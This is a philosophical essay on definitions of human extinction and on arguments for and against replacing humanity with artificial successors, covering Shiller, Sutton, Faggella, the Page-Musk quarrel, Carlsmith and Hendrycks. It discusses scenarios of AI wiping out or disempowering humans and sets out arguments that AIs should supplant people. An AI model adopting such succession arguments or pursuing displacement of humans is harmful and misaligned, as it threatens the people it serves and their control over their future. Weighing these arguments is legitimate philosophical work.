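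Humanity could also end while the species survives. Suppose a virus permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason. People stay healthy and fairly contented, and conscious machines look after them while continuing our science and writing new music. *Homo sapiens* survives, but if humanity requires reason, humanity has ended. An impartial judge might still think that most of the future's value was safe, because the future would have plenty of happy, intelligent beings.

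Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives an example of the third event without the other two. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, but not make humans die out any sooner. If the Earth held 50 million people at a time instead of eight billion, they might still have good lives and read Shakespeare. But if the value of the future depends on how many good lives it contains, more than 99 per cent of that value would be lost.

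AI could also leave humans alive but powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose all real influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be prosperous, like the ten million contented people in one valley of a planet that machines own. Whether most of the future's value has been lost depends on how good the machines' lives are and how much it matters that people run their own affairs.

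### Greaves's impartial definitions

Greaves asks which events should count as existential catastrophes. She finds two faults in the simplest answer, the extinction of the human species. The first is that humans will die out eventually whatever we do, because the universe will at some point be unable to support life. If we lasted as long as physics allowed, our extinction would hardly be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide our decisions, so only premature extinction should count.

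Her other objection is that we shouldn't fixate on the species. She thinks human extinction would be especially bad because humans are unusually sentient and intelligent. Our sentience gives us a greater capacity for well-being than most animals have, and our intelligence has let us raise living standards and might let us settle other planets. A species that replaced us could have both features, whether we made it or it evolved from one of our competitors, so its takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

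She therefore proposes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The word "sentient" excludes the unfeeling system, which Bostrom's definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life would include. People who had moved to another planet would still count because they came from Earth, but unrelated aliens would not, so the aliens' survival couldn't make our extinction less of a catastrophe.

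In a footnote, Greaves considers unfeeling machines that replace us and then create large numbers of happy beings. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe either, because it matters more fundamentally that the long future contains many beings with good lives. Under her definition, however, it seems to be one, since intelligent, sentient life would have gone extinct before the machines started it again. The footnote fits her impartial approach better, because an impartial judge would have little reason to object to a week-long gap followed by a million years of happy beings.

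Extinction also isn't the only outcome that could be this bad. After a nuclear war, the survivors might never rebuild, and a dictatorship with advanced technology might keep nearly everyone miserable for ever. Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that costs humanity a large fraction of the value of its future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Let *V* be the value of the future as things stand, *V*ₓ its value after such an extinction, and *V*ₑ its value after some event *E*. Then *E* is an existential catastrophe if

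(*V* − *V*ₑ) / (*V* − *V*ₓ) > *α*,

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 units, or 100 without humans, because some animals would go on having good lives. A dictatorship that reduced it to 200 would cost 800 of the 900 units that depend on humanity, or 89 per cent. That is an existential catastrophe on the lower threshold but not quite on the higher one.

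The formula depends on what "humanity" means, because *V*ₓ depends on who has to go extinct. Suppose we share the world with conscious AIs that would be fine without us, so that the future is worth 1,000 units with us and 900 without us. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, the value of humanity's future is 100 units. Our painless extinction would lose all 100, so it would be an existential catastrophe even though nine-tenths of the future's value remained. If "humanity" includes the AIs, *V*ₓ might be close to zero, and our extinction would lose only about a tenth of the value. Greaves intends the broad meaning, but someone who used her formula with the narrow one would reach the opposite verdict.

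Someone with a special concern for humans can accept her impartial conclusions and still find our replacement terrible. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that they will probably end up favouring a quicker end. If he is right, someone who wants the future to stay human shouldn't expect its impartial value to support that preference indefinitely.

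### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a conclusion nearly opposite to Greaves's. She begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings, then describes three cases in which humans survive but humanity arguably doesn't.

In the Last Man Standing scenario, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can keep themselves alive and have children, but the population will never recover. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would be reassured that a few happy people had survived. In the Stupid Virus scenario, everyone loses the ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government makes every human life wretched, and extinction might be a relief.

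Finneron-Burns also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. He also argues that we can value humanity for its own sake without wanting more people at any one time. Finneron-Burns agrees that someone can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting a second one. But humans die, so she compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep replacing the old ones. She admits it is unclear how many trees make a forest or how many humans make up humanity.

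We might define humanity by what humans can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, culture and flourishing, but then humanity could continue without any humans. Finneron-Burns imagines that everyone uploads their minds into machines, or that conscious AIs take our place. These beings make discoveries, appreciate art, live longer than we do and never feel physical pain. Bostrom and Ord define humanity without reference to our species, so they can accept such beings as its continuation.

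Finneron-Burns suspects many people would object that it matters that *humans* do these things. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity ends in Last Man Standing, because two people are unlikely to flourish or make cultural progress. It also ends in the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth, and if uploads or AIs replace us, however well they live. She concludes that it is "no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humans to go extinct.

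Finneron-Burns's cases show that people want more than the survival of the species, but not that humanity ends when the other things they want disappear. Greaves could call Hell on Earth an existential catastrophe that humanity survives, which seems a more natural description. If the world government fell after two hundred years, historians would say that humanity had survived a terrible period. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity would have ended and then begun again. She could reply that only a permanent loss counts, but then people living under that government couldn't know whether humanity still existed.

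Her conclusion about intelligent life is even harder to accept. She may mean only that replacement by machines would be as much an end of humanity as an empty planet, which follows from her definition. If she means that the two outcomes are equally bad, then on her view billions of happy uploads would add no value to a dead world. A less extreme view is that their happiness is good but doesn't make up for the loss of humanity. Similarly, a widower may be glad he remarried without thinking that his second wife makes up for the death of his first.

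### Testing the value of human bodies

To explain why bodies matter, Finneron-Burns appeals to Williams's idea that something can matter to us without mattering to the universe. We feel kinship with our own species, so it may matter to us that humans are the ones who think, make art and flourish.

Sauchelli isn't persuaded. He thinks this kinship would need a strong enough justification before it could be a good reason for practical choices, such as which policies to adopt. In one way he asks too much, since a father doesn't have to justify the value of family before he rescues his daughter. And if most people alive want human bodies to exist in the future, a government has some reason to take that into account, just as it might protect an old forest because people love it.

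But it isn't clear that kinship favours bodies. Suppose creatures with bodies just like ours have evolved independently on a distant planet, and have reason, culture and flourishing too. A disaster threatens both them and Ruth's town, and we can either save the strangers or upload the townspeople. If human bodies were what mattered, we should save the strangers. I suspect most people would upload the town, because its people are our friends and relatives and remember the same streets as we do.

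Finneron-Burns could answer that the strangers don't have *human* bodies, because they don't belong to *Homo sapiens*. But that would exclude them because of their ancestry rather than anything about their bodies, and the townspeople had human parents before they were uploaded. So Sauchelli's objection succeeds in part. Kinship may well be a strong enough reason to act, but it is a poor reason to exclude uploads of people we know. It is a better reason to exclude AIs that have no connection with any of us.

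Someone who thinks bodies matter could instead point out that much of a good human life is physical, including shared meals, dancing, nursing a baby and growing old. That would explain why bodies matter, but only to the extent that a virtual body couldn't provide the same things. It also fits badly with Finneron-Burns's own view that uploads could have better lives than ours.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against the more general idea that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, human bodies have no such additional value, and happy successors could replace everything lost in extinction. Someone who holds a human-centred axiom could still appeal to loyalty.

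### Kinds of extinction, and why they might be bad

Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction and describes three that matter for the debate about AI. In *terminal extinction*, *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever. In *final extinction*, it disappears and leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. It would also cause normative extinction, since nothing it did would have value.

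Writers use these labels differently. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal extinction" only for cases without successors, and adds *phyletic extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a posthuman species. What counts as normative extinction also depends on what someone thinks successors ought to be like. Hoel would presumably apply the term even if our successors were a civilisation of happy, conscious beings, if they could not understand Shakespeare.

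Torres suspects many people who warn about AI of caring only about final and normative extinction, and thinks that anyone who loves our species should be wary of them. The warning is useful, but someone can be willing to accept the end of *Homo sapiens* without wanting it. Similarly, someone may not mind a language disappearing when all its speakers' children prefer another, and still be horrified by a plan to ban it.

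Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, also sorts views about why extinction would be bad. Going extinct is a process and being extinct is the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or die early. On *equivalence views*, nothing else about extinction is bad. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humans is also bad, for instance because it prevents future happiness or leaves science unfinished. Torres puts Jonas in this group because Jonas thought morality itself would disappear with us. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if there were no humans, usually because of how much people suffer or damage nature. Most still oppose killing anyone.

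Parfit's best-known example about extinction shows how these views differ. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second prevents all future lives. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. But the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. On an equivalence view, the outcome gets worse with each death but no worse after the last one. On Parfit's view, the last death makes it far worse, while pro-extinctionists think things start to improve after that death.

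They disagree more sharply about an extinction without violence. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that convinces everyone, through good arguments and without coercion, that having children is wrong. Our species then dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. Sidgwick, by contrast, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres mostly favours the equivalence view but has some sympathy with the others.

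The continuity form of the axiom, which requires the future to stay human, is an unusual further-loss view because under it equally happy successors would not make up for the loss.

### A century of willing uploading

Suppose that uploading becomes safe and cheap, and everyone chooses it. People stop having children. Over the next century, technicians scan each person's brain just after a natural death and start an upload. The last biological human dies peacefully at 101, and the next morning her upload has breakfast with her uploaded brothers. The uploads are conscious and happy, continue human culture, and don't age.

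We can then change one fact at a time. In the *forced* version, a government uploads healthy people against their will and destroys their brains in the process. In the *unfeeling* version, everyone chooses to upload, but the uploads have no experiences. In the *uncopied* version, nobody uploads. People design new AIs, which are conscious, happy and steeped in human culture, and willingly leave the world to them. The table shows whether each kind of ending has happened in each case.

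| Kind of ending | Willing | Forced | Unfeeling | Uncopied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* has died out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing remain (Finneron-Burns) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No organisms properly related to *Homo sapiens* remain (Sauchelli's *H*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody remains who is biologically human or a copy of a human brain | No | No | No | Yes |
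| No moral agents that we gave rise to remain (Ord) | No | No | Unclear | No, if the AIs are moral agents |
| No successors of any kind remain (Torres's final extinction) | No | No | No | No |
| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life has ended early (Greaves) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Most of the future's value is lost, judged impartially by welfare | No | No | Yes | No |

Bostrom's definition of humanity gives the same answers as final extinction, provided that uploads and AIs count as life.

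In the willing version, the answers depend mainly on whether a definition requires a living body. If a wide psychological view of survival is correct, the bus driver and everyone else who uploaded are still alive. Humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense has then ended, even though its last members all still exist. If animalism is correct, they have all died, but of natural causes, as they would have anyway. An equivalence theorist would not object in either case.

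The holder of the continuity form may object, but it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. To keep biological humans going, some people would have had to raise children in a way of life that nobody wanted any more. Finneron-Burns observes that what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for individual humans. Her example is climate change, where people might have to give up comforts so that humanity lasts longer. In the uploading case, the people making the sacrifice would get nothing they wanted from it, and their children might not either. The holder could reasonably ask for volunteers, but forcing people to have children would be much harder to defend.

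#### Using force

Force would turn a peaceful century into an atrocity, but it would not change any of the answers in the table, because definitions of the end of humanity depend on who is left, not on how the others disappeared. Torres similarly argues that if an AI that counts as "human" on a broad definition destroyed our species, the event would be more like genocide than the murder of all humanity, because some of humanity would have survived.

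The impartial measure of value counts the victims, but they hardly affect the result. Even if each of eight billion forced uploads were a murder, the victims would be only 0.0016 per cent as numerous as Sagan's 500 trillion future people. So an event can be one of the worst crimes in history without being an existential catastrophe. An equivalence theorist can more easily condemn it, since on that view extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short.

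#### Removing consciousness

If the uploads feel nothing, the verdict under Greaves's definition of extinction changes. So does the measure of value, on the usual assumption that nothing has value for a being without experiences. Under the definition based on copying, humanity has still survived, unless that definition also requires consciousness. Under Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity has ended, but it had also ended when the uploads were happy, so this definition doesn't distinguish uploads that feel nothing from happy ones.

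Equivalence views also have trouble with a civilisation that has accidentally replaced itself with machines that feel nothing. Everyone died a natural death, nobody suffered, and people were free not to have children. They were badly mistaken about what would happen next, but none of them lived to find out. An equivalence theorist could say that it is bad for people when their most important plans fail, even if they never learn of it. Otherwise the view implies that nothing bad has happened.

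Nobody in the story could be sure beforehand which version they were in. Suppose they thought it 90 per cent likely that uploads would be conscious. In hindsight, universal uploading would have lost either almost none of the future's value or almost all of it. Greaves leans towards a definition that uses expected value, an average weighted by probability. By that measure, uploading everyone loses about 10 per cent of the value, far below either of her thresholds, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. But it still carries a one-in-ten risk of one, and that is a very good reason for some people to wait before uploading.

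#### Removing the copying

Only the definition based on copying gives a different result in the uncopied version. On Greaves's impartial view, the new AIs are as good as the uploads if their lives are as good. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should bring about such a replacement.

How much the people involved lose depends on whether they would have survived as uploads. If so, they have given up lives of indefinite length so that strangers can exist. If uploading would only have made copies of them, they have lost much less, because they die at the end of an ordinary lifetime and leave the world to others, as every earlier generation has done. The remaining difference is that earlier generations left it to their children, and the makers of these AIs might reasonably disagree about whether the AIs are close enough to being children.

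## The case for replacing humanity, and the replies

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. The continuity form of the axiom, which requires the future to stay human, rules this out. But most people who dislike the idea have never thought about axioms and would give other reasons, and if those reasons cover every case, the axiom adds nothing.

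### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to give them much better lives than humans have.
3. Resources are limited, and they would do more good supporting these beings than supporting humans.
4. If we can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
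5. Humans could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. Therefore, once we can build such beings, we should bring about human extinction and leave them our resources.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. He thinks their lives could be better than ours because evolution shaped us for survival rather than happiness. We get ill and die, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Engineers could design artificial beings without these problems. Such beings might also need fewer resources, since they could live without farmland.

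The argument depends most on the principle about future generations. Shiller starts from a more familiar one, that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for instance by heating the climate. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one. If their lives are worth living, our emissions haven't made any of them worse off. So we did wrong by choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one.

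Suppose one energy policy leads to a population with a well-being of 60, and a slightly more expensive policy leads to different people with a well-being of 80. If it is wrong to choose the first policy, we have a reason to prefer the second population. We would have the same sort of reason to prefer artificial beings with a well-being of 95 to the people at 80. Shiller sees no principled point at which this reasoning stops applying.

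He compares his view with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. But the comparison also suggests a limit. A couple may have good reason to pick the healthier of their two embryos but no reason to prefer a still healthier embryo from strangers. If so, the principle ranks the children the couple could have together, not every child that anyone could create.

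The argument also applies to animals and to the artificial beings themselves. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. The artificial beings would also have to be replaced as soon as somebody could design happier ones. Shiller could accept this, and the replacements would stop if some design had the best life possible.

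His conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being much smaller than the one before, with artificial offspring to keep the last people company. He also says that people who keep having children may be doing nothing wrong. He would even accept a token number of humans in small communities, for diversity. This would satisfy someone who wants there always to be humans, unless they also want a human civilisation.

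One objection is that struggle and failure give our lives depth. Shiller replies that engineers could give artificial beings whatever failings were good for them. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. He replies that it is probably easier to design a new being than to repair an old one, and that even a perfected human body would need a lot of food and space. Uploading weakens this reply, because Ruth's upload needs no farmland either. If resources are the problem, we could upload existing people rather than replace them with new beings.

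He admits that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we can create artificial minds or that we could know we had done so, claim that something about us is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations very little. He considers doubts about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that anyone who relies only on those doubts would have no objection left if they were resolved.

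### People who welcome successors

Some people who work on AI think that successors are coming whether we choose them or not. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a four-step argument for this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He concluded that succession by AIs or augmented humans is inevitable.

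The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that beings who gain power over others will replace them, or that we should welcome an inevitable succession. Sutton's separate reason for welcoming succession is that he thinks the universe is moving from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, as animals do, to things that intelligent beings design. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting this change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Bernard Williams would have asked why we should side with the universe, since it doesn't favour any outcome.

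Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien and horrifying. But what we call them won't affect whether they are conscious or how they treat us.

His views on consent are hard to reconcile. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary, but Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist. He may mean that governments shouldn't hold AI back out of fear, while individuals remain free to refuse it. He also thinks it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. But we could refuse to enslave AIs without letting them replace us.

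Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should perhaps let it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

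The guests also disagreed with one another. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. By the same reasoning, the human spirit would also live on in a library after everyone had died.

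Faggella's written definition doesn't quite match his spoken one. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as describing an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three, but a system could have all three without any conscious experience. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the astrophysicist Martin Rees says that whether humans should step aside depends on whether the machines are conscious. Effective accelerationists, who want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, put their faith in growing intelligence instead. Their founder, Guillaume Verdon, says the movement has no particular allegiance to biological material.

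*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views attract people in the industry because someone building a technology that might end humanity feels less torn if they believe that ending humanity would be heroic. This may well be true, but having a motive to hold a view doesn't make the view false, and opponents also have a motive, since most of them want to go on living.

### Page, Musk and the use of force

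The best-known quarrel about replacement was between Larry Page and Elon Musk in 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk described it under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, and said that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is Musk's version of a private conversation, and he says Page no longer speaks to him.

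The view that Musk attributes to Page is much harsher than Shiller's, because it sets no limit on how humanity ends. A person can reject it without favouring humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens who plan to kill us and take the Earth. They are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander expects that even Page would want us to fight back. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property are reason enough to reject such a takeover.

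People also have a claim against being pushed aside, even if no one kills them. Machines might gradually take over the economy, without any single act that looked like an attack, until people could no longer afford land or food, or had no influence on the laws they lived under. If people never agreed to the change, they could complain that others had taken away their livelihoods and their say in how they live, and this complaint doesn't depend on their species.

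Shiller's version is meant to avoid all this, but extinction is difficult to combine with the freedom to have children. Suppose 99 per cent of eight billion people stop having children, and the other 80 million have three per couple. If their descendants do the same, each generation is one and a half times as large as the one before. After twelve generations, or about 360 years, there are more than ten billion people. Humanity would die out without force only if nearly every group that wants children changed its mind. An impatient government might deny these families land, and then Shiller's premise that extinction would do people little harm would be false.

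### What if the successors feel nothing?

Anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious will deny that we can build minds that match ours. If the doubt is correct, replacement would exchange billions of lives that can go well for none. But a doubt isn't a proof, and someone who wants to maximise expected value might go ahead anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the successors would be conscious, and let *k* be the value of their lives, if they are, divided by the value of the human lives that the same resources could support. If unfeeling successors have no value, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

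*pk* > 1.

If the probability is 5 per cent, the successors would have to do more than 20 times as much good with the resources as humans would. Shiller's supporters may find that easy to believe, since the successors would need no food and never fall ill.

Waiting is better than either choice, though. If the future could last ten million years, a century of research into consciousness would take up 0.001 per cent of it, whereas nobody could undo a mistaken extinction. Doubt about consciousness is therefore a very good reason to postpone replacement, but it would be a reason never to go ahead only if we could never resolve it.

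Alexander takes the possibility of unfeeling successors seriously and adds two conditions for acceptable AI successors. He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly many separate individuals, rather than something like a hive mind. He also hopes that they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any capable machine will study physics, because physics is useful for almost every goal, but music may be an accident of how our brains developed. Engineers who ruthlessly optimised an AI for one task might produce one that had no use for music.

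Alexander thinks merging with AI wouldn't guarantee any of this. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects partnerships between brains and AIs to go the same way, and to be no longer worth building by the time we could build them.

Even among AIs that met all his conditions, he would be most willing to accept those that didn't want to replace us by force. He leaves open whether the future should be human. He disagrees with people like Page mainly about what will happen by default, since he thinks AIs will be fit to inherit the world only if people work hard to make them so.

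### What equal value does not repay

Suppose a town could demolish its medieval cathedral and use the stone for a slightly more beautiful one. Most people would refuse, and they needn't think the old building is the best possible. They value this particular cathedral, and an equally or more beautiful one wouldn't make up for its loss. People value languages, family recipes and the blue whale in the same way.

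Shiller's principle leaves this out. Under it, we weigh the well-being of later generations against costs to ourselves, and the loss of the last speaker of Welsh may affect neither. Samuel's related objection to the people she met in New York is that value is always value to someone. If they say that AI would be more valuable than humanity, we can ask to whom. Williams also held this view, and it allows the townspeople to keep their cathedral without first proving that keeping it is better independently of anyone's point of view.

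Shiller replies that valuing a species doesn't mean preserving it no matter what else is lost, and that small communities could preserve ours. But a few thousand people could keep alive only a few of the world's languages and hardly any of its football leagues. Still, he is right that attachment can be outweighed. People who love a cathedral might demolish it to save a hospital. The gains he promises are enormous, so attachment to particular things makes replacement harder to justify without ruling it out. The objection would also be weaker if the successors continued some of what people are attached to, for example by speaking Welsh.

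### Sharing the future

Replacement isn't the only alternative to permanent human control of AIs. In his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how beings with different values should live together. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) In the opening essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024), he describes AGIs as a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than us, and says that creating them is frightening. He recommends gentleness towards animals, aliens and AIs, but he also recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears until one ate him.

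Robin Hanson, who regards artificial minds as humanity's descendants, accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has a point. One common argument for distrusting AIs is that even a small error in a powerful being's values could ruin the future. Carlsmith points out that the same argument applies to other people, whose considered values probably differ from ours too, so anyone who followed it consistently would trust only themselves.

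Carlsmith sees the danger from AI as partly a larger version of an old problem, how to balance power between people who disagree. Humans have developed ways of handling it, including tolerance, property and respect for each other's boundaries. A paperclip-making AI has none of these, because it treats everything as material for its own goal. Carlsmith objects to picturing humans as the same kind of agent with a different goal.

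Shiller's principle is rather close to that picture, with well-being in place of paperclips. If resources should go to whoever can turn them into the most well-being, then nobody is secure in what they have. But a neighbour who would enjoy my garden more than I do has no claim to it, and happier beings likewise have no claim to the Earth just because they are happier. So Carlsmith's essays give us a reason to deny that resources must go where they do the most good. The same norms would protect a peaceful AI from us, and they would still allow people to give their gardens away. Carlsmith doubts, though, that such norms are enough to ensure a good future.

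### The argument from connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, attacks the idea that well-being counts equally whoever has it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposes that each of us should care about others according to how much of our own pattern they carry, meaning our memories, values, relationships and projects. For someone with the pattern *u*, an outcome has the value

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

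where *w*(*i*) is the well-being of the being *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is its connectedness to the pattern, a number between 0 and 1. An egoist gives everyone else a connectedness of 0, and a utilitarian gives every sentient being a 1. Hendrycks thinks that both are wrong. A father who saves his own child from a fire before two strangers isn't biased, because much more of his pattern lives on in the child.

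A community also has a pattern of laws, history and mutual trust, and its officials have a duty to look after it. Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to power an AI that feels pleasure thousands of times more intensely than any human. A utilitarian might have to tell her to sell, but Hendrycks thinks selling would be a betrayal because the AI has no connection with the city.

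Hendrycks fears that utilitarians will one day want to replace humanity. Suppose there were a billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units each, and a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living, worth 0.01 each. The people's lives would total 100 billion units and the AIs' a trillion, so a utilitarian who compares totals would have to prefer the AIs. He avoids this result by dividing the credit for any piece of information among all who carry it.

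For example, suppose that a community's pattern consists of 100 units of information. Twenty are common knowledge, which any AI trained on human writing also has. The other 80 are the community's own history and friendships, which only its 1,000 members carry. If each member has a well-being of 10, the value of the outcome is 10, because the members' shares of the pattern add up to 1. Now add 999,000 AIs that have only the common knowledge and a well-being of 1. They take over nearly all the credit for it, and the value falls to

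0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2.

Another billion such AIs would make almost no difference. If the AIs replaced all the humans, the value would be only 0.2, and it would rise only to 4 if their well-being were 20, twice that of the humans.

This only prevents replacement by sheer numbers, though Hendrycks says it prevents replacement. In the example, AIs with a well-being above 50 would bring the value above 10, so the formula would favour them. Shiller has in mind beings whose lives are much better than ours, so he could accept the formula and still argue for replacement if their lives were good enough.

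The formula also has worrying results among humans. A newborn baby and a refugee who arrived this morning both carry almost none of a community's pattern. Hendrycks allows that a small connection can still matter when somebody's need is great, but most people would say that the baby matters because of what can happen to her, not because of how much of the pattern she carries.

Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on whether a mind is human. He denies that a mind's hardware determines its identity, and he wants AIs to join human communities slowly, through particular roles and long relationships. An AI that had shared a family's life for sixty years would carry much of the family's pattern. If such AIs outlived the family, much of what Hendrycks wants to protect might continue in them.

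### Every generation gives way to another

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years. People we never chose will own our houses and vote in our elections, and they will probably reject some of our deepest convictions. We don't call this a catastrophe, so it is fair to ask why being succeeded by artificial beings would be one.

Sutton uses the comparison to argue for acceptance, since children have always grown up with values that seem strange to their parents. Musk was more cautious in his testimony, comparing AI to a very clever child whom nobody can control once it has grown up, but whose parents can teach it to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Patel told Sutton that being human doesn't make a generation safe, since we would be alarmed about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis, even though they would be as human as we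 are. The comparison therefore can't show that every succession is acceptable, because some successions between human generations would be unacceptable.

Ordinary succession also has safeguards. Children spend nearly two decades learning from people already here, and each year's babies are a tiny fraction of the population. They have brains like ours, so we can be confident that they feel pain and that most will come to love somebody. A company could start a million copies of an AI in an afternoon, and they might be unlike us in ways nobody had noticed. These are good reasons to distrust a sudden handover, but a slow one could keep most of these safeguards if artificial beings arrived a few at a time and grew up in families.

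In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because they would belong to a "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that go on after we die. Someone who spends her career on a cure for cancer would find it less worthwhile if she knew nobody would be around to benefit. Even if artificial offspring never got cancer, they could continue her other projects. This argument gives us a reason to create artificial offspring but no reason to stop having human ones.

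A parent might say she prefers the next generation to non-human successors because it includes her own children. But many people have no children, and they don't usually regard the next generation as a disaster. If people can accept being succeeded by other people's children, they need another reason to reject successors who are equally conscious, decent and familiar with our way of life, and the one that remains is that these successors aren't human.

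### The case that only the axiom decides

Suppose that over 400 years more and more couples choose to raise artificial children. Researchers have somehow established that these children are conscious. They are separate individuals with happy lives, who argue about philosophy, write songs and visit their grandparents' graves. Nobody copied them from a human brain, and their minds work quite differently from ours. No one pressures couples who want human children, but fewer want them each decade, until none do. The last two humans die in their nineties, with an artificial daughter holding their hands.

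This handover satisfies the objections that didn't rely on the axiom:

| Objection | What it denies in Shiller's argument | Does it apply to this handover? |
|---|---|---|
| People have rights against killing and displacement | That extinction would cost people little | No, everyone chose freely |
| Machines may feel nothing | That we can build minds that match ours | No, the successors are conscious |
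| Equal value does not repay the loss of particular things | That only well-being and costs to ourselves count | Only a little, because the successors keep most of these things |
| AIs must meet Alexander's conditions | That acceptable successors are easy to get | No, these meet them |
| Others may keep what is theirs (Carlsmith) | That resources must go where they do the most good | No, people gave them away |
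| Well-being counts more in those connected to us (Hendrycks) | That well-being counts equally whoever has it | Hardly, because the successors grew up with us |
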